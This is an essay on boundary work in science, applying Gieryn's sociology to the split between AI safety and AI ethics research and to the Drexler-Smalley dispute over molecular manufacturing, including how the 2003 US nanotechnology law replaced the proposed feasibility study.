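# How boundary drawing decides which AI risks count as legitimate research

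## What boundary work is and which AI risks are in dispute

In the sociology of science, boundary work is what people do to mark some claims, people or questions as belonging to a science and others as outside it. Scientists do it when they call a rival's theory pseudoscience, and funding agencies do it when they list the subjects on which they will accept proposals. In research on artificial intelligence (AI), much of the boundary work concerns risk. Some researchers study the chance that AI will one day kill very large numbers of people, while others study discrimination by systems already in use. Members of both groups have been told that their subject is a distraction from the real one.

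The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that the borders of a discipline shape what its members read, whom they work with and how they judge one another's papers. These borders also affect whom politicians and the public treat as experts. The effects grow stronger once journals, funders and university departments build the borders into their rules.

### From a philosophers' problem to a scientists' problem

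The demarcation problem is how to find a rule that separates science from other intellectual activity. Auguste Comte held that only science used reasoning and observation to establish laws. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the rule that a theory is scientific only if some possible evidence could refute it. The sociologist Robert Merton distinguished science by its norms, such as disinterestedness and organised scepticism. Critics then found that much ordinary research lacks these features and that some activities nobody calls science have them. In 1983 the philosopher Larry Laudan called demarcation a pseudo-problem.

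In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) noted the irony that scholars were arguing over whether anyone could separate science from non-science while other people did so routinely. School administrators put chemistry in the curriculum and leave out alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funds some physicists but no psychics. Gieryn therefore treated demarcation as a practical problem for scientists, and asked how they solve it and what they gain. In his account, boundary work means attributing selected characteristics to science (to its methods, practitioners and values) so that some other activity falls outside it.

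Popper wanted to know where the line between science and non-science belongs, whereas Gieryn wanted to know how people come to draw it where they do. Gieryn's question would be worth answering even if a philosopher found a perfect criterion, though Gieryn did not expect one. After studying further cases, including cold fusion and organic farming, Gieryn (1998) reported in *Cultural Boundaries of Science* finding no stable criteria that absolutely separate the two.

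In his 1983 paper, Gieryn names three goals and pairs each with a form of boundary work. Scientists who want authority and careers in territory that others hold engage in expansion, contrasting themselves favorably with the current holders. Those who want to deny authority and resources to rivals inside the field engage in expulsion, using labels such as "pseudo" or "amateur" (Gieryn called this "monopolization" in 1983; "expulsion" came into use later). Those who want to keep politicians out of their work engage in the protection of autonomy, usually by blaming someone else for bad consequences.

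John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, is Gieryn's example of expansion. Tyndall wanted public money and teaching posts for science, but the clergy and the engineers stood in the way. The clergy had authority over natural events (the state still called for public prayers against cattle plague and cholera) and over much of education. The engineers had built steam engines and telegraphs with little visible help from scientists. Tyndall described science as empirical and useful when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical when he argued against the engineers. In the second case, he presented it as a search for unseen causes that needed no more practical justification than Homer's *Iliad*. Gieryn does not accuse Tyndall of bad faith, since research is both practical and pure and Tyndall stressed whichever side suited the opponent.

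Gieryn's example of boundary work that protects scientists' autonomy is a 1982 report by a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences. The Reagan administration was then trying to restrict the circulation of research that might help the Soviet military. The panel separated basic research at universities from its technological use, and blamed leaks mostly on equipment sales, espionage and illegal conduct by companies and individuals. When it discussed funding, the panel drew this separation less sharply and described basic research as the foundation of American technology.

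### How Edinburgh's anatomists expelled phrenology

Expulsion matters most for disputed risks, and Gieryn's example of it is phrenology in the early nineteenth century. The physician Franz Joseph Gall taught that the brain is the organ of the mind, that each mental faculty has its own organ within the brain, and that the size of each organ measures the strength of its faculty. Phrenologists believed they could judge those sizes from bumps on the skull. The public regarded the best-known phrenologists in Edinburgh, including George Combe, as legitimate scientists until at least 1820.

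The city's anatomists and their allies first objected to phrenology's ties to religion. Combe claimed that phrenology gave Christianity a philosophical basis, and phrenologists explained piety by the size of an organ of "veneration". The anatomists, who wanted peace with the Church, replied that people on a quasi-religious mission could not weigh evidence dispassionately.

Combe and the philosopher William Hamilton also disagreed about method. Combe held that the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, governs sexual activity and is larger in men. Hamilton took measurements and found the opposite. Combe replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one, so Hamilton's measurements were irrelevant. Hamilton concluded that it was pointless to argue about a law that defined no phenomena.

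Combe and Hamilton also disagreed about who should judge. Combe told audiences in 1818 to observe nature for themselves, and complained that the experts could not be impartial because most had already declared their contempt. Hamilton thought the public too ignorant to follow the finer points, and challenged Combe to produce one practical anatomist who would stake a reputation on phrenology.

Both sides had something to lose. Anatomists at the university studied the structure of the body and moral philosophers studied the mind, while phrenology claimed both subjects. Combe wanted phrenology to be recognized as a science partly to advance social reforms, such as the rehabilitation of prisoners.

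The anatomists won the dispute, and Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of Logic. The Edinburgh School of Arts barred phrenologists from its lecture halls, the Royal Society of Edinburgh rarely took up their questions, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science never formed a phrenological section. Physiological psychologists later adopted some of Gall's ideas but did not admit Combe to their field.

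### Telling quality control from a refusal to look

Gieryn's method explains why the anatomists wanted a boundary and how they argued for it. It doesn't show whether phrenology was true, because people with a strong stake in a conclusion are often right about it.

Phrenology's critics were mostly right. *An empirical, 21st century evaluation of phrenology* (Parker Jones, Alfaro-Almagro and Jbabdi, 2018) used MRI scans of 5,724 people to measure the curvature of the scalp at about 41,000 points on each head. It found no significant correlations between curvature and lifestyle measures chosen to represent Gall's faculties. Some of these measures were chosen half-jokingly (beef-eating represented the instinct for murder), so the result is weak evidence about any single faculty. A second test, which didn't use the lifestyle measures, found almost no relation between the bumps on the head and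 the folding of the brain underneath. This contradicts phrenology's premise that the shape of the skull reflects the shape of the brain.

The early critics of phrenology had a stake in the dispute, and they rejected a true idea along with the false doctrine. Parker Jones and colleagues quote a reviewer who in 1815 dismissed phrenology as "thorough quackery" and, in the same review, rejected the idea that the brain has specialised parts. That idea has been central to neuroscience since the 1860s.

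Telling whether people were controlling quality or excluding a risk without examining it therefore requires evidence beyond their motives. Answering four questions provides most of that evidence.

- Did anyone assess the claim? Hamilton's measurements were an assessment. Refusing somebody a lecture hall is not.
- Who did the assessing? Competence and self-interest often come together, as they did in the anatomists, and it helps to find a judge who had the first without the second.
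- By what standard? Vagueness was a fair complaint against phrenology, provided the critics held accepted theories to the same rule.
- Could the verdict change? If no result would reopen the matter, the exclusion no longer depends on evidence.

A field does not have to test every idea, and a funder may reasonably pass over an unpromising one. Parker Jones and colleagues concede that resources are limited, and that scanning thousands of people just to check a long-abandoned theory would have been unrealistic and perhaps unethical. But a decision not to test an idea reflects priorities and does not show whether the idea is true. The same distinction applies to AI and to the dispute between Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley over building products molecule by molecule.

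### Two research communities and two kinds of harm

AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability, transparency and the effects of AI on people and groups. For example, in a well-known 2018 audit, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that face-analysis systems made more errors on some combinations of skin colour and sex than on others. AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI, but its exact meaning is in dispute, and many people use the name only for work on highly capable systems and very large harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe one example, a technique called debate, in which an AI system defends its answer against challenges from another system so that a human who could not check the answer directly can judge who won.

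Near-term harm is harm that deployed AI systems cause now or will soon cause. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, cites a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm, up to human extinction. Examples would be an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon, or humans losing control of AI. Writers usually call the risk of extinction, or of something equally final, "existential risk". In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

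Boundary work occurs around both kinds of harm. Tao and Varshney (2021), in *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society*, applied Gieryn's categories to a Twitter exchange of June 2020. A program for sharpening images had turned low-resolution pictures of Black, Hispanic and Asian people into white-looking faces. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, attributed this to training data made up mainly of white people. Gebru, who then co-led Google's ethical AI team, replied that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to dataset bias, and told LeCun to listen to people from marginalised communities. Tao and Varshney read Gebru's reply as expansion, an attempt to bring lived experience into the field as a source of knowledge, and LeCun's position as a boundary that excluded it. This is a plausible account of who was claiming authority, but it has no bearing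 on whether LeCun was right about what caused the program's errors, which anyone could test by retraining it on different faces. *Abstracted Away* (2026) describes a similar boundary within AI ethics, where work based on lived experience loses standing while other researchers gain it through quantification.

Catastrophic AI risk has received little careful assessment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that, as late as January 2025, hardly any scholarly publications rigorously set out the case against it, and the familiar objections circulated in popular media. People who rejected the risk therefore had few developed arguments to cite, and those who accepted it had met few serious opponents in print.

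### Where the labels overlap

*Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts the two labels only "for the sake of convenience", and adds that some people count alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values, as a third camp. The subjects also overlap. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, observe that ethics researchers who work on transparency and safety researchers who work on interpretability both face the problem of opaque models. Among authors with at least two papers in their collection, 51 per cent had a mixed record. A few keywords from both lists were enough to count as "mixed", but the figure is still some evidence against two entirely separate groups. One expert told the interviewers for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same".

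Groups that differ this much can still work together if they share what Star and Griesemer (1989) call a boundary object, a term or thing that lets groups cooperate while each understands it differently. Their paper, *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects*, describes a zoology museum in Berkeley whose amateur collectors and professional biologists wanted different things. Both groups used maps of California with the same outline, but the collectors filled theirs with trails and campsites, and the biologists filled theirs with ecological zones. "Alignment" is somewhat like a boundary object. As Roytburg and Miller describe it, safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers ask whose values the system should follow. However, the museum also had strict rules for labelling specimens and keeping field notes, which made the amateurs' finds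 usable by the biologists, and a shared word without such rules does less to help groups cooperate.

Judging by their worries, many AI researchers seem to belong to neither camp. In mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 of them for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) and asked what one thing worried them most. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs. Bias was named by 4.5 per cent, alignment and control by 4 per cent, and existential risk by 3 per cent. Fewer than one in ten of those invited took part, and opinion may have changed since. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let 272 experts each pick three concerns from a list of 24. Their choices were also spread out, with weapons and cyberattacks first at 26.8 per cent, ahead of the centralisation of power and disinformation.

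A poll by the group AI Impacts, which worded the question differently, gives a different impression. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, half of the respondents put the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI at 5 per cent or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because many of the questions seemed to assume an existential-risk point of view. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5 per cent chance and name misinformation as the greater worry. The 3 per cent figure therefore does not mean that the other 97 per cent think the risk unfit for study.

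## How molecular manufacturing lost the name nanotechnology

In the late 1980s, most American newspaper stories about nanotechnology drew on molecular manufacturing, Eric Drexler's proposal to build products by mechanically guiding molecules into place with atomic precision. By 2004, US federal agencies were giving researchers almost a billion dollars a year for nanotechnology, but the word had come to cover nearly any research on very small structures. Richard Smalley, the field's most prominent advocate, maintained that Drexler's machines could never work.

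### What Drexler proposed

Drexler started from biology. Living cells contain molecular machines such as the ribosome, which joins amino acids into proteins in the order a gene specifies. In *Molecular Engineering* (1981), Drexler argued that chemists who learned to design proteins could build machinery that positions reactive groups (the parts of molecules that form new bonds) with atomic precision. As the historian McCray (2005) explains in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, these machines would then build a second generation, and engineers could eventually make devices and materials to exact atomic specifications.

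In *Engines of Creation*, a 1986 book for the general public, Drexler called such machines assemblers. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares the assembler to an industrial robot that holds reactive molecules and controls where and when they react. Making anything of useful size would take enormous numbers of assemblers, so they would first have to copy themselves. *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003) retells Drexler's example of a rocket engine. Assemblers go into a vat with fuel, raw materials and a "seed" that holds the plans, and they build the engine in less than a day. Drexler also expected molecular machines to repair cells and halt ageing.

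Self-replication was also the danger. Escaped replicators that could feed on living things might multiply until they had consumed all life on Earth, a scenario Drexler named "gray goo". The same book therefore has chapters called "Engines of Abundance" and "Engines of Healing" and another called "Engines of Destruction". Drexler thought the technology was inevitable, so he concluded that the United States and its allies should pursue it vigorously and prepare for its abuse. In 1986 he and Christine Peterson founded the non-profit Foresight Institute to spread both messages. Both the promise and the warning assumed that assemblers were possible and would be extremely powerful, so anyone who wanted to calm the fear had a reason to dispute that assumption.

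Drexler soon came to think an accident unlikely. In 1990 he wrote that a replicator designed for a vat of special fluid could no more survive in nature than a car could refuel from tree sap. Keiper, who is sympathetic to Drexler, adds that a terrorist or an enemy state might still design one that survives in nature. Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, later calculated how quickly replicators could destroy the biosphere, though nobody knew how to build them. In theory they could do it in under three hours, but the burst of heat they produced would alert the authorities. Replicators slow enough to avoid noticeable heating would need about twenty months.

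The technical case came in *Nanosystems* (1992), a textbook based on Drexler's doctoral thesis. Drexler summarised it eleven years later in an exchange of letters with Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. The design was now a desktop factory with computers, conveyors and positioning devices of various sizes. The smallest devices would perform mechanosynthesis, which means making chemical bonds by mechanically bringing reactive molecules together. Larger ones would join the resulting parts into products, including more factories.

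Drexler expected such factories to be very productive because their parts would be so small. A part that moves at a given speed completes a stroke a million times more often if the stroke is a million times shorter, and output per kilogram of machinery rises by the same factor. He calculated that suitable reactions could run at millions of steps a second, with about the same reliability as switching in a computer.

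### A definition by size

Drexler made the word "nanotechnology" popular, but Norio Taniguchi of the Tokyo University of Science had proposed it in 1974 for technology precise to about one nanometre, a billionth of a metre. In *Rage against Self-replicating Machines*, Granqvist and Laurila (2011) traced the word from 1986 to 2005 through interviews, congressional hearings, the journal *Science*, newspapers and Foresight's newsletter. They found an early competing definition from October 1987, when Britain's National Physical Laboratory offered funding for nanotechnology, which it defined as manufacture and measurement between 0.1 and 100 nanometres. By 1990 Foresight was complaining in its newsletter about this "broader, British meaning".

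A definition by size doesn't specify what people are building or how. US officials later defined nanotechnology as work at 1 to 100 nanometres that can control matter at that scale and exploits its unusual properties there. Much of chemistry, materials science and electronics already fitted this definition. According to Keiper, an official of the National Science Foundation (NSF) told Congress that photography was a kind of nanotechnology. A physicist told Granqvist and Laurila that "failure is not an option" because the field was so broad.

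The term's breadth suited people seeking funding. Mihail Roco, a mechanical engineer at the NSF, spent the 1990s building support for a programme across several federal agencies. The Cold War had ended, so physicists and chemists could no longer rely on the Soviet threat to justify their budgets, and Congress was worried about Japanese competition. Funding for biomedical research, by contrast, was on course to double. One lobbyist told Granqvist and Laurila that a nanotechnology initiative was a way to get elected officials excited about the physical sciences. Roco took the plan to the White House in March 1999, and President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in January 2000.

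Its advocates owed something to Drexler. In 1992 he described molecular manufacturing to a Senate subcommittee under Al Gore as a clean way to make things. McCray considers this the most visible discussion of nanotechnology on Capitol Hill up to then. Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering a spherical form of carbon, said that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his work in the field. He spoke at Foresight's conferences in 1995 and 1997. In 1998 Neal Lane, soon to be Clinton's science adviser, told a House subcommittee about manufactured objects that could repair themselves, an idea that McCray traces to Drexler's writings.

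Smalley still promised a revolution but rejected the assembler. In June 1999 he told Congress that a "golden new era" was about to begin, but in written testimony he dismissed Drexler's version as a dream that would always remain a fantasy. Foresight's members looked for another name. Peterson wrote in 1998 that "wannabes looking for funding" had picked up the old name, and that the group would probably have to keep moving to new terms. Drexler settled on "molecular manufacturing".

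Peterson's complaint is understandable, but the change of meaning can be explained without a plot against Drexler. The definition by size appeared in another country a year after his book, and researchers already working on very small structures had their own reasons to want a common label. Still, the change let the NNI's supporters keep a word that people found exciting because of the machines, without having to defend the machines themselves.

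### Bill Joy's essay and the fear for funding

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy warned that new technologies, including self-replicating machines, might wipe out humanity, and urged researchers to give up work on them. Drexler had cited the same danger as a reason to do the research first. Joy had spoken at Foresight events and knew the industry, so critics could not easily dismiss him as an enemy of technology.

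Congress had not yet approved money for the NNI. At a Senate hearing that May, Christopher Bond, who chaired the panel responsible for the NSF's budget, mentioned the "hysteria and fear" around genetically modified foods, and the NNI's supporters could imagine their own program provoking the same reaction. The Stanford biophysicist Steven Block told *Science* that researchers needed to divorce themselves from "the lunatic fringe". The fear kept spreading after Congress approved the money. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about a swarm of escaped nanomachines, had a first printing of more than 1.5 million copies, and in 2003 the press reported that Prince Charles was worried about grey goo.

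McCray found no direct evidence that Joy's essay affected the congressional debate in 2000. Senators worried about duplication between agencies and the lack of a long-term plan, and lobbying by the semiconductor industry helped to overcome these doubts. The NNI advocates' fear of losing public support was plausible, but the record of that year does not show that they lost any.

The Foresight Institute later explained Smalley's attack on molecular manufacturing as a response to Joy, made to protect the NNI's funding. But Smalley had already called the idea a fantasy ten months before Joy's essay appeared, so the essay can't have caused his disbelief. It may well have made him more insistent, since Baum reports that Smalley thought speculation about dangers threatened public support for the field. As with Edinburgh's anatomists, Smalley's scientific claims have to be judged separately from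 his motive for making them.

### Fingers, enzymes and water

Smalley published his best-known objections in *Scientific American* in September 2001. He pictured the assembler as a hand that picks up single atoms and puts them in place. An atom in a reaction interacts with its neighbours, so the hand would need many fingers to control them all at once. But the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so not enough of them would fit into a space about a nanometre across. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. The "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom might bond to the finger holding it and fail to come off.

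Drexler replied in an open letter that his proposals did not include the atom-gripping fingers Smalley described. An enzyme or a ribosome brings reactive molecules together without gripping every atom, because the atoms in each molecule stay bonded to one another. His 1981 paper supports him, since it is about positioning reactive groups. But *Engines of Creation* had told the public that assemblers could "place atoms in almost any reasonable arrangement", so Smalley had some excuse for reading him that way.

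*Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed this letter and three more in December 2003. Smalley answered that fingers would do no better with whole molecules, which have even more atoms to control. In response to the comparison with enzymes, he wrote that enzymes work in water and can't make silicon crystals, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. He argued that an assembler that used enzymes would share these limits, and one that didn't would need chemistry that nobody had discovered.

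Drexler explained in his second letter that his factories would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, as solvents and random thermal motion do in a flask. There would be few side reactions because molecules would not meet by chance, and a machine could hold two molecules in the right alignment and make them collide repeatedly until they reacted. He pointed out that chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond using known reactions, some of them in vapour. If a set-up gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or aim for a different product.

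In his last letter, Smalley made a better argument than the one about fingers. He accepted that a robot arm could make two molecules react, but expected the wrong reaction most of the time. For the right one, the atoms have to follow a particular path through many dimensions as bonds break and form (a group of N atoms has 3N position coordinates), and an arm pushes along only a few. He thought the list of reactions that would work reliably under such crude control was "very, very short", and that anything better would need a tool much like an enzyme, which would have to work in a liquid.

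The number of dimensions alone can't settle the matter, because a chemist with a flask controls no atom individually and still gets useful products. A factory, however, would need the right product at almost every one of an enormous number of steps. People have to calculate or test whether each reaction is that dependable. Drexler's letters included no list of such reactions. He referred Smalley to *Nanosystems*, and the magazine printed his drawing of one proposed step, in which a device deposits carbon. He gave only a rough outline of how engineers would get from molecular machines in solution to a working factory.

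Smalley left just as much unanswered. He discussed none of the calculations in *Nanosystems*, and he did not explain why reactions that already work in vapour could not work under mechanical guidance. He treated Drexler's failure to provide a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work, which does not follow. The two men were also partly arguing about different machines, since Smalley was attacking the self-replicating robot in Drexler's 1986 book and Drexler was defending the factory he described in *Nanosystems* in 1992.

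Drexler wrote that his analysis had withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny, but it had received little. When Garfinkel and Drexler (1990) debated the subject in print, an introduction described critiques of its feasibility as "nonexistent in the public discourse" until then. As late as 2003, Keiper wrote that nobody had mounted a serious and sustained challenge. Keiper counted this in Drexler's favour, but it may only mean that most chemists had not examined his analysis.

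Two physicists found fault with Smalley's case against Drexler's programme, and their criticism carries some weight because they doubted the programme themselves. Philip Moriarty said in an interview, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, that Smalley had misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis but had raised other important criticisms. Moriarty's own doubt was narrower, in that he could not see why people claimed that the proposed schemes would extend to practically all elements. Richard Jones described himself as a sceptic in *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* (MNT stands for molecular nanotechnology) and answered no to the title's question.

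Neither physicist's criticism of Smalley shows that Drexler was right. Jones later listed steps that the programme would have to take, and in the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* he reported little progress on them. Work on some had apparently stopped around 2008, and he knew of no work on others. This counts somewhat against Drexler's optimism, but it is weaker evidence that the machines are impossible, because a field with little money would progress slowly even if they were possible. Granqvist and Laurila note that Foresight's affiliates got no government funding.

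### Scared children and wrong experts

Smalley ended the exchange by turning from chemistry to children's fears. He described a talk to about 700 school students near Houston who had written essays on "Why I Am a Nanogeek". In nearly half of the 30 best essays, the students wrote that they believed self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of those students were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler, and he asked other chemists to help him reassure the children.

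This is what Gieryn called expulsion. Smalley put Drexler in a "pretend world" and the chemists in the real one, and gave the children's fear as a reason for chemists to unite against him. That fear was not evidence that assemblers were impossible, although if they were, Drexler had frightened people for nothing. The children might have got it from *Prey*, which had come out the year before.

Drexler also drew boundaries. In 2001 he wrote that many researchers whose work seemed relevant were "actually the wrong experts", excellent in their disciplines but with little knowledge of systems engineering. He made the same argument in the letters, telling Smalley that his questions "reach beyond chemistry to systems engineering". This was fair for some of the questions, since a chemist has no special authority on how a factory handles transport or recovers from a broken part. But Smalley's main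 question was whether two molecules would react in the intended way, which a chemist is qualified to judge.

The new name, "molecular manufacturing", identified Drexler's project and separated it from whatever else people were calling nanotechnology. Foresight had already tried to keep its ideas apart from science fiction by using the spelling "nanotek" for the fictional kind in its newsletter. Drexler also presented his project as Richard Feynman's. In 1959 Feynman, later a Nobel laureate in physics, had given a talk on manipulating matter at the scale of atoms. Drexler came across the talk in 1979, two years after he had begun to think about molecular machines, so it lent him authority more than it gave him the idea. Smalley's allies also claimed Feynman as a predecessor, and Clinton quoted Feynman when he announced the NNI.

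Drexler also asked twice for an independent scientific review of molecular manufacturing. That request differs from the rest of his boundary work because a review could have gone against him. Smalley did not respond to it.

### How two camps formed in the press

Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, asked why so many people saw the exchange between Drexler and Smalley as a scientific controversy with two sides. They examined other people's accounts of the exchange, then the boundary work of the two men, and then the boundary work of the publications involved. They call these publications "para-scientific" media, meaning magazines that have close ties to formal scientific publishing but also address other kinds of expert, such as investors or officials. For example, *Chemical & Engineering News* is published by a scientific society but carries news and opinion as well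 as reports on chemistry.

Kaplan and Radin found that Drexler and Smalley had used the magazine to shape the field, but that journalists and editors had also used the two men. They simplified a complicated set of uncertainties about nanotechnology into two polarised views, which attracted readers and influenced policy and research agendas. Kaplan particularly emphasised editorial decisions in a talk titled *Bounding Nanotechnology*.

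The printed feature fits this account. Its editors took an open letter from Foresight's website, arranged three further letters around it under the heading "Point-Counterpoint", and asked whether assemblers were "physically possible". That question calls for a yes or no answer, which leaves little room for Moriarty's position that guided chemistry might work for some materials but not most, or for the view that assemblers were feasible but a century away. The question of danger had just as many possible answers, since a reader could think grey goo absurd and still worry about people deliberately designing weapons.

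Earlier coverage had also divided people into sides. In 1996 *Scientific American* ran a six-page news story on nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute called it inaccurate and biased in *Foresight Debate with Scientific American*, and several rounds of public argument followed. After the 2003 exchange, readers who didn't know the chemistry had to decide whom to trust. In the blog post *Clash of nanotech titans* (2003), a journalist admitted to being unqualified to say which man had the science right, but felt confident questioning the motives of Smalley's supporters.

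Scientists as well as the press created the division. Smalley was already calling Drexler's idea a fantasy in 1999, and Block, another scientist, used the phrase "lunatic fringe." The 2003 feature's effect on policy is hard to measure, since Congress had passed its nanotechnology Act the month before.

The split did not give the scientists full control of the word either. Granqvist and Laurila found that the older meaning persisted among the public, partly because the NNI's own supporters kept describing nanotechnology as a revolution that would change the world. Foresight had spent fifteen years trying to win back the word or replace it, but it conceded more than the scientists did. From 2004 it put the benefits first and played down self-replication, and in 2005 it restated its mission as ensuring the "beneficial implementation of nanotechnology".

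## How a US law dropped the feasibility study and which risks were funded instead

The NNI began as a presidential programme and had no statute until December 2003. The House had passed a version of the bill that May that would have required the independent review Drexler wanted, but the version President George W. Bush signed ordered a study of a different subject.

### One clause in two versions

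David Wu, a Democrat from Oregon, proposed the review on 1 May as an amendment to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), known as H.R. 766. The House Committee on Science adopted it by voice vote. The bill named "molecular manufacturing" and gave the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government, three years to study it. The Academy had to describe the state of the technology, identify the main barriers, review relevant research and seek a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. If it was, the Academy had to estimate when the technology might work on a commercial scale and recommend a research agenda.

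The House passed the bill six days later by 405 votes to 19, according to a summary by the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Senate passed a revised text on 18 November, and the House accepted it on 20 November. The revised text became the U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003). The U.S. Code, the compilation of federal laws in force, shows how the clause changed.

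| | House bill, May 2003 | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the feasibility study | "Molecular manufacturing" | "Molecular self-assembly" |
| Required content | State of the technology, barriers, relevant research, a consensus if possible, a timeframe and a research agenda | Technical feasibility only |
| Topics for a second study, on safe or responsible development | Self-replicating machines, their release into nature, distribution of molecular manufacturing development, encryption, defensive technologies, "human brain extenders", artificial intelligence | The same list without the distribution of molecular manufacturing, and with "enhancement of human intelligence" in place of brain extenders |

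The two subjects are different processes, though they sound alike. In self-assembly, molecules bump into each other in a fluid and stick together where their shapes fit, while Drexler's proposal depends on machines to put them in place. Chemists and manufacturers already used self-assembly in 2003, so The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, concluded that the new wording had made the study useless.

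Confusion between the terms may have played some part. *Too Little, Too Late?* (Bennett and Sarewitz, 2005) called "self-assembly" the crucial attribute of Drexler's vision. If two specialists in science policy could confuse the terms, a congressional aide could too. But a lobby group had also asked for a change.

### The lobby group's reasons

In autumn 2003, leaders of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies selling or developing nanotechnology, told the staff of Senator John McCain, who chaired the committee handling the bill, that the House version had a troublesome section. They wanted the government to concentrate on technologies with "relatively demonstrable market potential in the next 15 years or so". Nathan Tinker, the Alliance's executive vice president, described the lobbying to a Semiconductor Digest columnist for *Nano re-created in business's image; is this the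 best of all futures?* (2004).

Tinker also doubted that anyone would learn anything from the study. He said it might cost $5 million and would end up collecting Drexler's writings and the proceedings of Foresight's conferences, which he described as "a lot of information about things that haven't been done".

The $5 million figure was hearsay, a number Tinker said people were "throwing around". The House Committee on Science's report on the House bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of about $700,000 a year for all the bill's outside advice and studies. Even at $5 million, the study would have taken about 0.14 per cent of the roughly $3.7 billion that the final Act authorised for 2005 to 2008, so cost alone is a weak reason for dropping it. Tinker's other objection, that the study would reveal nothing new, was more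 serious.

Drexler's supporters blamed the Alliance. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, mocked them for inventing "an elaborate fantasy" in which "some devious cabal" had removed the research from the bill. His denial is compatible with Tinker's account, since a trade association that complains to a senator's office is doing ordinary lobbying. But he openly dismissed Drexler's ideas in comments to *US News*, which Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reproduces. He agreed that people already knew self-assembly was possible, doubted that the study would look at molecular manufacturing, "knowing the parties influencing the study", and said that "the legitimate scientific community" had no interest in Drexler's "futuristic sci-fi notions".

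That last remark was boundary work, and it was too sweeping. Foresight Institute's *Questioning why molecular manufacturing is dismissed* points out that Jim Von Ehr, the founder of Zyvex, sat on the Alliance's advisory board and had said publicly that he believed in molecular manufacturing.

Tinker's account shows that the wording changed after the Alliance asked, but not why McCain's staff acted. The Alliance had also objected to the mention of self-replicating machines, which Congress left in. Bennett and Sarewitz, who interviewed the legislative staff, say that congressional procedure made small changes easy to get. Science bills have a low priority in Congress and usually pass by unanimous consent, so one unhappy member can block them. One Democratic representative used this leverage to add public discussions, such as citizens' panels, to the Act against the wishes of the Republican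 staff and the White House. A clause with few defenders could presumably be removed just as easily.

Politicians kept using the grander idea to promote the programme. On the day the House accepted the final text, Representative Michael Burgess of Texas spoke of moving "from an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication", as The New Atlantis noted.

### The risks that gained official standing

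In April 2003, before Wu offered his amendment, the House Committee on Science held a hearing on the social effects of nanotechnology. The witnesses included people who took the distant risks seriously, such as Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, who asked for a feasibility study, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who accepted some of Drexler's technical assumptions.

The committee's briefing paper for the day, printed in the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), treated those risks as less credible. It summarised Bill Joy's warning about self-replicating robots and added that many experts thought it "better suited to the realm of science fiction". It described the possible effects of nanomaterials on health and the environment as "one of the more salient concerns", because very small particles might easily enter living things and poison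 them.

Little was known about this danger either. According to the same paper, researchers had completed few comprehensive studies, and early work suggested that some common nanomaterials were harmless. But sunscreens containing nanoparticles were already on sale, and toxicologists could expose cells or animals to the particles and measure the effects. Nobody could run a comparable test on an assembler. These are good reasons to study toxicity first, but they aren't evidence that the risk from assemblers is small.

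Toxicity research also fitted existing institutions. Another witness, the chemist Vicki Colvin, directed a centre at Rice University, where Smalley also worked. The NSF was already funding the centre to study how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment. The committee's report on the bill named toxicology, changes in the workforce and the ethics of enhancing human abilities as significant questions. The final Act required the programme to set up a centre to study nanotechnology's "societal, ethical, environmental, educational, legal, and workforce implications".

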